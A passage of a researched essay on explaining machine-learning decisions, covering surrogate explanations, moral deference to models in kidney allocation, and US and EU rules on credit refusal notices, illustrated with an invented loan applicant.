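Lazar starts from the procedure, but his argument leads back to the features. He wants the public to know which rules a system applies, what data it learned from, and whether a tiny change in the input would reverse a decision. He also wants explanations to show when someone has relied on a correlation where the decision called for a cause. He thinks browsing history plausibly shouldn't affect anyone's creditworthiness or insurance premium. The public can't object to a lender using it unless they can find out that the lender does.

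Lazar also argues that a community governs itself only if it has some understanding of why those acting for it decide as they do. He compares a community that relies on opaque models to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. That person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But a community that has tested a model on new cases has evidence that it works, which the horoscope reader lacks. This gives the community a reason to rely on the model, just as a patient has a reason to take a drug that has passed its trials even if nobody knows how it works. The comparison is therefore more convincing as an objection to untested models than to all unfamiliar features.

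### Can testing replace explanation?

In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people usually have no right to an explanation of a particular bureaucratic decision, and that no such right follows from public reason. They also reject a right to a higher-level explanation. According to MINT Research, with which both are affiliated, they accept that explanations can serve important purposes but think a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

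There is a good case for this when the aim is to make sure a system works. Suppose a regulator tests the lender's model every year on new borrowers, publishes the error rates for different groups, and orders changes when they are too high. This may protect Lena from a bad model better than a letter about her application would. It could also give Binns and Lazar much of what they want, since it gives the public a reason to accept the procedure.

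An audit is less useful to someone who wants to plan or complain. The regulator may find that the model wrongly refuses 10 percent of good borrowers, but Lena still wouldn't know whether she is one of them or what she could do about it. But some of these needs can be met without explaining the model. The lender could let refused applicants send in further evidence, such as a nurse's shift schedule, though applicants would have to know which evidence was relevant.

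### Explanations that do not show how the model decided

Many researchers hope to avoid choosing between accuracy and explanation by explaining a complex model's predictions afterwards. One common method fits a second, simpler model that imitates the first as closely as possible on inputs similar to a particular case. Ribeiro and his co-authors used this method to show students the snow behind the wolf classifier's predictions.

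*The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (Babic and Cohen, 2023) objects that the simpler model is not the one that made the decision. Its example is an invented law school that uses college grades and admission test scores to predict which applicants will do well. On 150 made-up applicants, a simple linear rule makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection.

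The line and the curve nearly coincide for applicants close to the average. For applicants with a very high test score of 175, the grade average needed is about 3.0 according to the line but about 3.4 according to the network. An applicant with 3.2 who trusted the explanation would expect a place and not get one. The school could draw a different line for that applicant, but then its explanations to different applicants would contradict one another.

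Babic and Cohen compare such explanations to those of a court clerk who looks for a pattern in the morning's parole decisions. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma, and tells a prisoner that the judge refused parole for lack of one. The judge may not have considered diplomas at all. If everyone who got parole had worn a blue T-shirt, that pattern would have fitted the decisions equally well. The clerk would know not to mention the T-shirt, but an explanation program might cite it. Babic and Cohen call such an explanation "a kind of moral sedative". They would rather have institutions choose openly between a simple model and a more accurate one. In their example, the institution would decide whether a readable rule is worth three extra mistakes in 150.

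The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a justification need not be the actual reason for a decision. On this view, a bank can cite an applicant's low income if that would be a proper reason to refuse the loan. This is plausible as a test of whether the refusal was acceptable, but it would not help Lena plan. If the lender told her that her savings were too small, she might save for a year, apply after another night shift and be refused again. A familiar stated reason could also hide a strange feature that nobody would then think to question.

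In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends simplified explanations. Judges and officials explain their decisions by their beliefs and aims, not by what happened in their brains. A judge might say that a sentence was lenient because the offender seemed remorseful. Zerilli argues that an explanation roughly like this is often enough to assess whether an automated decision is justified, provided that it also tracks the system's behaviour. The law school's line doesn't do so for applicants with a score of 175, so he need not defend it. Unnamed features pose a further difficulty, because people can treat a lending model as if it believed that Lena was short of money, but they can't state a belief about a pattern they have no words for.

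### From description to approval

Even an exact explanation of how a model decided only describes the model. Selbst and Barocas argue that people who use such a description to judge whether a model is justified usually rely on intuition without acknowledging it. The explanation of the wolf classifier seemed to settle whether it was justified only because people already knew about wolves. They have no such knowledge to help them judge a model that relies on an email domain.

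Intuition is often useful because people know many things that are not in the training data, but it also makes untested explanations easy to believe. People can similarly mislead themselves when a lender lets them experiment with a model, for example by moving sliders for income and debt to see how the score changes. Selbst and Barocas warn that with a complex model this could "placate" people more than inform them. After a few tries, a user tends to settle on the simplest rule that fits, such as "more income always helps", although the effect of income may depend on dozens of other inputs.

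They also object that explanations that only tell people how to get a better result shift responsibility for bad outcomes from the system's designers to the people it affects. If the lender advises Lena to apply at noon, it becomes her job to work around a rule that the lender hasn't defended.

Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document why they built the model as they did, including the alternatives they rejected and the constraints they worked under. Such records could help people justify or condemn the use of a strange feature without knowing why it is predictive. Suppose the lender's records showed that it had also tested a version of the model that left out the hour of application and was just as accurate. Lena could then object that the lender had refused her because of a feature it didn't need, even if nobody ever found out why people who apply at night default more often.

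## Could a model find a morally relevant feature that people have missed?

A lender can check its model against records of who repaid, but a hospital has no records of which patient ought to have received a kidney. If a model trained on moral choices came to rely on a feature that nobody had considered, its users would therefore have to judge for themselves whether the feature was morally relevant or only correlated with those choices.

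### Predictive and moral relevance

Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. A model predicts that Ana would live another 15 years with the kidney and Ben another 10, based on a pattern in their blood tests that no doctor can describe. The pattern is predictively relevant because it helps to forecast survival. A feature is morally relevant if it gives the hospital a reason to favour one patient. The pattern itself is hardly a reason, but five extra years of life may be one, so the pattern can matter as evidence. Some evidence of this kind seems wrong to use. Wealth may also forecast survival, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, report that the vast majority of their survey participants did not want it to influence who gets a kidney.

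People already care about survival, so a model that finds a new predictor of it hasn't found a new moral consideration. To find one, a model would have to be trained to predict something moral, and the obvious candidate is people's own verdicts. But a feature can predict verdicts without being a good reason for them. In the mugshot study, for example, grooming helped predict whom judges would jail but was probably a poor reason to jail anyone. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that a network trained on written descriptions of moral problems would have to treat even the choice between "a" and "the" as a possible predictor of which acts people call wrong.

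People can also care about the same feature for different reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about who should receive a kidney. Some wanted to consider a patient's past drinking because it might show how well the patient would look after the organ. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for what they had done. If doctors discovered that former heavy drinkers looked after new kidneys as well as anyone else, the first group would no longer have a reason to consider past drinking, but the second group still would. A model that had learned only how much drinking counts against a patient would not distinguish between these reasons.

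The choice of inputs limits what a model can find. In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh (2021) imagines a job applicant, Nora, whose society values her autonomy in overcoming very difficult circumstances. If nobody can derive that trait from the measured facts about her, no amount of training will reveal that it matters.

### Is there a pattern to find?

Many philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some non-moral way. On this view, called supervenience, if one remark is cruel and another is not, the remarks or their circumstances must also differ in some other way. This seems to imply that a learner with enough non-moral facts could work out which acts are cruel.

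John McDowell argued that cruel acts may have nothing in common that someone could recognise without already understanding cruelty. Philosophers call this idea shapelessness. Väyrynen stresses in *Shapelessness in Context* that shapelessness is a claim about what is possible in principle, so it is not enough to show that a pattern is too complex for language or thought. A network might learn an unnamed feature, meaning a pattern too complex for people to state, but if moral terms are shapeless, there is no such pattern to find among the non-moral features.

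Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, defend the opposite view. They describe someone who hears that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong, then learns that it saved a life and judges it right, then learns that it cost many more lives and judges it wrong again. Each change of mind responds to a descriptive fact. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their main argument, which runs roughly as follows:

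1. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples.
2. They can then apply those words correctly to new cases.
3. The best explanation is that the cases have something in common that people have latched onto.

The cases may have something complicated in common. Wittgenstein thought that games share no single property, only overlapping similarities. One game may resemble a second because both have property F₁, the second may resemble a third because both have F₂, and the third may resemble a fourth because both have F₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four then share the property of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃. They add that moral words apply to things because of what those things are like. If right acts followed no non-moral pattern, they argue, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" so consistently.

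Tsu is not persuaded, because nobody has produced the pattern common to all games, and if it is enormously complex, it is unclear how people could have learned it. Experiments by the psychologist Eleanor Rosch suggest that people learn the features of typical examples, which other examples may lack. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. Jonathan Dancy, who denies that morality depends on general principles, also argued in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) that learning from examples does not require the kind of similarity his critics have in mind.

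McDowell's own explanation is that people who use a moral word share a way of life, including a sense of what is outrageous or forgivable. Tsu gives the example of a grown man in China who dresses in colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. Local people see filial piety in the dance, but a foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not understand why anyone calls them pious.

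Neither side has proved its case. People recognise faces without being able to say how, so the complexity of a pattern doesn't show that they can't have learned it. Rosch's results are evidence against a property shared by every example, but a network could still learn without one, by measuring how close each case is to a typical example.

If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a network trained on enough sound verdicts could in principle learn a moral pattern that people follow but cannot state. If the network disagreed with a verdict, the verdict might be wrong. If moral terms are shapeless, a network given only non-moral descriptions could fit every past case and still go wrong on the next, much as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far. McDowell's argument allows either outcome, since he claims only that there need not be a pattern.

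Experiments with neural networks have not settled the matter. Dancy suggested that such networks might show how someone could classify moral situations without principles. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* raises doubts about his suggestion using simple networks that classify moral cases. Today's language models are far more capable, and a moral and political philosopher writing in Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* calls them "preternaturally capable at normative reasoning of a certain kind". But they learn from text full of moral words, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith could say that the models have learned the pattern, and McDowell could say that they have learned a moral outlook from the people who wrote the text.

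### Acting on a verdict that nobody understands

Suppose that a network favours Ana over Ben on moral grounds that it cannot put into words. A surgeon who simply follows it accepts a moral claim only because of its source, which philosophers call moral deference. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses several possible objections to it. For example, there may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or trusting others may damage one's character. The objection most closely associated with her concerns moral understanding, which requires grasping why something is right. On this view, an action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right. The surgeon may choose the right patient, but cannot act for those reasons without knowing them.

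One reply is that this makes deference second best but not wrong. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) accepts that testimony gives people at best knowledge without understanding, but denies that they would do better to ignore reliable testimony. Howell, in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, allows that it might almost always be right to defer when finding out for oneself would be very burdensome, because the alternative is a serious risk of acting impermissibly. Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, and that this duty sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert.

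Another reply is that advice can produce understanding. In *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Boyd distinguishes deferring to a speaker from cooperating with one, and argues that cooperative testimony can give the listener moral understanding. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, in *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, also want artificial moral advisers to inspire people to act morally instead of just telling them what to do. An adviser that can explain itself might satisfy Hills, but one that relies on an unnamed feature cannot, at least until somebody names the feature.

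For an institution, moral worth seems less important. Ben loses nothing if the hospital picks the right patient without understanding why, but he may die if it picks the wrong one. A hospital that made worse choices so that its staff could act from understanding would put their virtue ahead of its patients. One person Keswani and colleagues interviewed welcomed the idea of letting a computer "do the cold math" and not having to feel guilty.

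But a hospital needs reasons for other purposes. It may owe Ben a justification that he could reasonably accept, and staff who don't know why a rule works may not notice when it stops applying. Enoch's argument also depends on having an expert to defer to. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* argues that moral deference seems suspect because people would be deferring to someone no better placed to judge than they are. A network could overcome that suspicion by proving more reliable, but the hospital would have to test it against the human verdicts it is supposed to improve on. The best available evidence might be that people who first disagreed with its output came to agree after learning more or thinking longer. If they changed their minds because they found a reason, the hospital would no longer need to defer to the network.

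Such a network would also face public distrust. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies, with over 2,600 participants, in which people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones even when both gave the same advice.

### Letting the public choose who gets a kidney

Researchers have tried a more cautious approach, in which people choose the morally relevant features and a model estimates how much each should count. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm chooses the swaps, and several sets of swaps may allow the same number of transplants. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked what should break such ties.

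The researchers first asked 100 people recruited online to name four attributes that should affect who gets a kidney and four that should not. Age was named 80 times as an attribute that should count and 10 times as one that should not. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for general health they were 44 and 9. Having dependents came fourth, with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the first three. They had mentioned age as an example in the instructions, which probably inflated its total.

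The researchers then gave each feature two possible values, which made eight imaginary patients, and asked 289 other people to choose between every pair. That produced 28 choices per person and 8,092 in all. To turn the choices into scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the two patients' scores. The researchers fixed the top score at 1.

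| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other major illness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | None | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | None | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | None | 0.011 |
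| 70 | 5 drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model predicts that about 60 percent of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker over a 70-year-old light drinker if both were otherwise healthy (0.103 / (0.103 + 0.070)).

The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants without using the scores. It then chose the solution with the highest total score from those with that many transplants. Nobody in the survey had chosen between, say, two patients of one kind and three of another, so Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to let the scores reduce the number of transplants.

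In 20 simulations of five years each, the old and new algorithms both matched about 61.7 percent of patients. The old one treated all eight kinds of patient alike, whereas the new one matched the top-scoring kind nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs that were hard to match because the patient had blood type O or the donor had type AB. When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, the results hardly changed. The morally important decisions were therefore mostly the choice of features and the ranking of patients, and the exact weights mattered little. They presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

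### What the scores leave out

The interviews by Keswani and colleagues show how much such scores can miss. They asked 20 American adults to imagine sitting on a hospital committee, discussed which features should count, and had them choose between three pairs of patients. Many models of moral judgement assume a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × years of life gained + w₂ × dependents + w₃ × years waiting + …

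In this formula, a second child adds as much as the first, and each year of waiting counts the same. Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that do not fit it. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because they thought losing a parent was terrible whether there was one child or two. Others gave weight to waiting time only once it approached the five to ten years that patients typically survive on dialysis. Some let one feature change the weight of another, for example by counting dependents only if they were young.

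Participants also gave different reasons for counting waiting time. Some thought a long wait showed urgent need, some thought it meant more suffering, and others thought it only fair to serve people in order. These reasons usually favour the same patient, but they favour different patients when one has just joined the list with a year to live and the other has waited ten years and is stable. Two people could disagree about that case even if their past choices fit the same weight for waiting time.

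Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered, and six were unsure of some of their judgements. The sample of 20 people is too small to show how common this is. One participant, who had dismissed the hours a patient could work after the transplant, later decided that these hours might indicate quality of life. The participant had first overlooked the possible relevance of a familiar fact, then noticed it by thinking about a particular case, and could say why it mattered.

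A neural network might predict these choices better than a weighted sum, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that people would trust it, because it would not reach its answers the way people do.

### Why the features come first

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, whose kidney project takes the same approach, give two main reasons for choosing the features before training. A model that may use any feature needs a vast amount of data to learn which ones matter. And if it does not use human categories, it "cannot reveal reasons" that people would recognise as reasons, even if it predicts their verdicts perfectly. Freedman and colleagues add that people have racial and other biases that they themselves reject, and that a model cannot learn directly from a patient's race if the descriptions never mention it. It may still use race indirectly, for instance through a postcode.

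Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg spoke to a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose a transplant recipient. They want a model to help surgeons in that position. They would train it on the surgeon's judgements and then correct for ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon could then use it to check whether a choice conflicts with the surgeon's usual values. This would reveal a mistake about familiar features, but not a morally relevant feature that nobody had listed.

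A list of features drawn from survey answers will have gaps, because people mention only what occurs to them. Freedman and colleagues suspect that many more participants would have accepted criminal record as a criterion if asked about it directly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to add features from the work of moral philosophers and to ask new participants whether the longer list is right. They admit that surveys can show only which features people think should matter, not which ones really should.

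People can easily recognize some morally relevant features they have missed once somebody points them out. Freedman and colleagues mention a proposal for the American kidney exchange to give priority to pairs from a "failed exchange", in which the donor donates a kidney but their partner never receives one. Few laypeople would think of this, but most could see at once why it might matter.

A model that isn't limited to a fixed list of features could help find other gaps if researchers treated the features it learned as suggestions. They could look for cases where it predicted people's considered judgements better than the listed features did, try to name what it was using, and ask people whether that counts as a reason. Ludwig and Mullainathan's work on mugshots shows that researchers can name such a feature, but also that it may turn out to reflect a prejudice.

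## Is it enough for a lender to name the feature it used?

An American lender that refuses a loan has to tell the applicant which features counted against them, but not why those features predict default. European lenders have to explain somewhat more, and European law bans some kinds of data from lending decisions.

### The American refusal notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main American law against discrimination in lending, entitles people to specific reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise their credit limit. Lawyers call such a decision an adverse action and the statement of reasons an adverse action notice. Congress added the requirement in 1976 because lenders who must give reasons should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or correct a mistake.

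Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the notice to be specific and to give the principal reasons. A lender can't just write that the applicant's score was too low or that the application didn't meet its internal standards. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the lender to disclose the factors it actually scored, even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". But the lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so it doesn't have to give a rational explanation, the plausible account of a variable's link to risk that reviewers of American insurance prices look for.

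These rules treat the two kinds of unfamiliar feature very differently. A lender that relies on a nonintuitive feature, such as an email domain, can comply by naming it, whereas a lender that relies on an unnamed feature cannot. The second lender could name the input instead, for example "your voice recording", but that is hardly more specific than "your application form". Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that credit laws dealt almost entirely with inscrutable models. A lender can satisfy such laws by describing its decision rules well enough, without showing that the rules make sense.

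The CFPB, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied the rules to machine learning in two circulars. In the first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it concluded that lenders may not use models so complex that they cannot identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. Lenders could try to explain a model afterwards with a simpler approximation, but they would have to check that the approximation was accurate, which the CFPB thought might be impossible for some models. The invented law school that explained a curved boundary with a straight line would have failed that check for some applicants.

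The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with lenders that could identify the real reason but preferred to give a more ordinary one. Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons, and a lender might be tempted to tick the closest one. In one of the bureau's examples, a lender uses a model and refuses an applicant because of their profession. Even if the lender believes that profession matters because it affects future earnings, a notice that cited "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law. Similarly, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably need to give details such as the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history".

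The profession example bears on the debate about whether a justification has to be the actual reason for a decision. The justification in the notice does have to be the actual reason, so a lender may not replace a strange feature with its own sensible explanation of that feature.

### A notice for Lena

Suppose Lena, the nurse who applied for a loan at three in the morning, applied to an American lender that uses a simple points system with a pass mark of 500. The numbers are invented.

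| Feature | Lena's points | Average of applicants who only just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment history | 210 | 200 | 255 |
| Income compared with the loan | 150 | 155 | 165 |
| Length of employment | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| Hour of application | 10 | 50 | 48 |
| Total | 465 | 505 | 573 |

An application at noon earns 55 points for the hour, so the same application would have scored 510 and passed.

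The lender now has to pick out the principal reasons. The commentary accepts several methods, and two of them compare the applicant's points for each feature with an average. If the lender compares Lena with applicants who only just passed, the hour is easily the main reason:

- Hour of application: 50 − 10 = 40 points short
- Income: 155 − 150 = 5 points short
- Length of employment: 100 − 95 = 5 points short

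If it compares her with all applicants, her repayment history comes first:

- Repayment history: 255 − 210 = 45 points short
- Hour of application: 48 − 10 = 38 points short
- Income: 165 − 150 = 15 points short
- Length of employment: 105 − 95 = 10 points short

Both methods are acceptable. Regulation B doesn't set the number of reasons a lender must give, although the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help. If a lender used the second method and gave only one reason, it would tell Lena about her repayment history but not the hour, even though she would have got the loan at noon. She could object that the commentary forbids leaving out any principal reason, but only if she suspected that the hour counted.

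Under the first method, the central part of her notice could read:

> We are unable to approve your application. The principal reason is the time of day at which you applied.

The lender wouldn't even have to write that the hour was too late. In the commentary's example, a notice may give the reason as "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Lena can guess that the late hour counted against her, because few people would think three in the morning a better time to apply for a loan than noon. But an applicant told only that the reason was the age of a car might guess wrong about whether the car was too old or too new.

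So Lena learns that the hour counted against her. She can look for a mistake, such as a clock set to the wrong time zone. But she doesn't learn how many points she lost because of the hour, whether applying at noon would be enough, or why the hour counts. If the hour were a proxy for night work, and night workers in her area belonged disproportionately to one ethnic group, she couldn't tell from the notice alone.

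Even so, the notice is more useful for a strange feature than for a familiar one. Without it, Lena would probably blame her income, and no journalist or regulator would think to ask about the clock. In a footnote to the 2023 circular, the CFPB similarly said that naming the feature precisely may matter more when its link to the decision isn't intuitive, because lenders don't have to explain that link.

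### What changed in 2025

Neither circular is still in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the dozens of documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. In the Federal Register (2025), the bureau gave three general reasons: it wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and it thought nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding guidance. It did not single out either circular as a misreading of the law, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

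The duty to name the feature comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circulars. The commentary that interprets the Act and the regulation is still in place. Under the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, which the site last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, lenders whose reason is missing from the sample form must still add it or tick "other" and explain. They still need not describe how or why the factor counted.

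Lenders no longer have the bureau's examples of how specific their reasons must be. A lender that gives "purchasing history" as a reason now has a better chance of defending it, because the regulation requires specific reasons but doesn't mention shopping data. The bureau is also less likely to act against the lender, since it announced that it would enforce only where a statute requires it to. However, other federal agencies and the states can also enforce lending laws, and Massachusetts soon did so.

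### The Earnest settlement

On 10 July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student loan company Earnest over its lending practices, including its use of AI models, as the lawyers Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025) reported. Earnest denied the allegations. No court ruled on them, so the settlement shows what a state regulator objects to but sets no precedent.

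Some of the allegations concerned refusal notices. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who turned down an application chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out educational features that Earnest's models used, and employees whose real reason was missing picked another. Earnest later used software to generate reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the model had refused the applicant, without any insight into the model.

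The attorney general also objected to one of the features itself. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults at each college. Applicants from colleges with high rates could get a worse score, which could lead to a refusal or a higher interest rate. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones.

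The default rate is a familiar feature. People at Earnest chose the model's inputs and weights themselves because they hypothesized that these would predict default, and most people could suggest why a college's record might help predict whether its graduates repay their loans. But being intelligible does not make a feature safe to use. A graduate who had never missed a payment could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. Even if Earnest had disclosed this in an accurate notice, the graduate would still have lost the points.

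Earnest agreed to stop using the default rate and the college's rank. It also agreed to test its lending models for discrimination every year, and to adopt methods for checking the reasons on every notice and for ensuring that it used interpretable models. The commitment to interpretable models goes beyond Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons but lets lenders decide what kind of model can supply them.

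The allegation about the default rate relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking rule can be discriminatory because of its effects, even unintended ones. A year later, the federal basis for such claims had shrunk. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule that the bureau published in April 2026, effective 21 July. The rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. None of these changes concerns refusal notices.

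Opponents have challenged the rule in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first suit, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). If the rule survives, an applicant such as Lena will still learn that the hour counted against her, but the information will be less useful, because her claim under federal lending law would be weaker even if she could show that the feature mostly hurt one ethnic group. She might still have a claim under state law, since Massachusetts also alleged that using the default rate was an unfair practice under its own consumer protection act.

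### What European lenders must explain

In the European Union, people who want an explanation rely mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A lender may still automate its decisions if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the applicant explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can demand that a person step in, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

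When Selbst and Barocas wrote, scholars disagreed about whether any of this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of the argument in two cases about credit scores.

The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan based on a SCHUFA score. The agency told the applicant the score and roughly how its scoring worked, but treated the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied the scores. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise applicants would lack protection, because the bank would have to explain a score it didn't understand, and the agency, which did understand it, would have no duty to them under these rules.

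In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

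A European lender could follow that suggestion by telling Lena that her application scored 465, that the pass mark was 500 and that the same application at noon would have scored 510. She would then know the direction and size of the effect, both of which an American lender may leave out. But the ruling doesn't oblige a lender to find out why people who apply at night default more often. The Court's suggestion also doesn't help much with unnamed features. If a model had refused Lena because of a pattern in her voice, the lender could truthfully tell her that it would have accepted her with a different voice, but she still wouldn't know what in her voice had led to the refusal.

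Article 22 also covers only solely automated decisions, so it may not apply to a lender whose staff seriously consider each case and treat the model's score as one factor among several. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even if a person made the final choice. The decision must significantly affect them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not pricing car insurance, so Article 86 would not cover a car insurer's surcharge for a Hotmail address.

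Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate the listed high-risk uses, until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not postpone Article 86, which is in a different chapter. But the right exists only for systems that count as high-risk, so it has little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

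Article 86 doesn't clearly require a lender to explain why a feature predicts default either. The "main elements of the decision" would surely include the hour at which Lena applied, but courts would have to decide whether they also include a reason for considering the hour. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling emphasizes the procedure that a company actually applied, which suggests that the main elements may not include such a reason.

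### Data that lenders may not use

Legislators can also rule out a kind of data in advance, so that nobody has to explain or defend its use in a particular case. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It bars them from using the GDPR's special categories of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and political opinions, and from treating social networks as a source of information about an applicant.

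The first of these rules may matter most for nonintuitive features. A person's debts are part of their financial circumstances, but the hour at which they filled in a form hardly is, however well it predicts default. On a strict reading, a lender covered by the directive could not use the hour at all. A lender might reply that the hour is relevant because it predicts repayment, but then any feature that predicts default would count as financial, and the rule would exclude almost nothing. The directive would probably not apply to the German furniture shop, whose digital traces did predict unpaid bills, because it exempts some interest-free invoices that customers pay directly to the seller within a short time.

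The ban on sensitive data is clearer but harder to enforce against a complex model. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that data can count as sensitive if someone can infer a sensitive trait from them, so a lender can't necessarily avoid the ban by using a list of pharmacy purchases instead of a medical record. A compliance officer could spot pharmacy purchases in the list of inputs, but would see nothing suspicious there if the model had learned an unnamed feature from ordinary-looking data. Such a feature might reveal just as much about a person's health or ethnic origin, as the networks that recognised race in X-rays showed.

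The directive also gives consumers a right to human intervention when a lender assesses them automatically. They can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. They can also give their view and request a review. Lena could use this right to bring up her night shift, provided the explanation mentioned the hour.

The AI Act's ban on social scoring, which has applied since 2 February 2025, covers companies as well as public authorities. It applies to AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. The Act prohibits such a score if it leads to bad treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. According to the preamble, the ban should not affect lawful evaluations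 carried out for a specific purpose, so ordinary credit scoring remains legal.

A lender that refused loans using a score built from years of grocery purchases would come much closer to violating the ban than one that used the hour of a single application. It couldn't defend the score simply by showing that it was accurate, because the ban has no exception for scores that predict well. It would have to argue that shopping and borrowing are related contexts, or that the score was a lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. The ban gives legal force to an objection much like the one Kiviat's respondents raised about data with no logical link to the outcome, but judges must still decide which parts of a person's life are related.

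## Must insurers and employers explain why a feature predicts?

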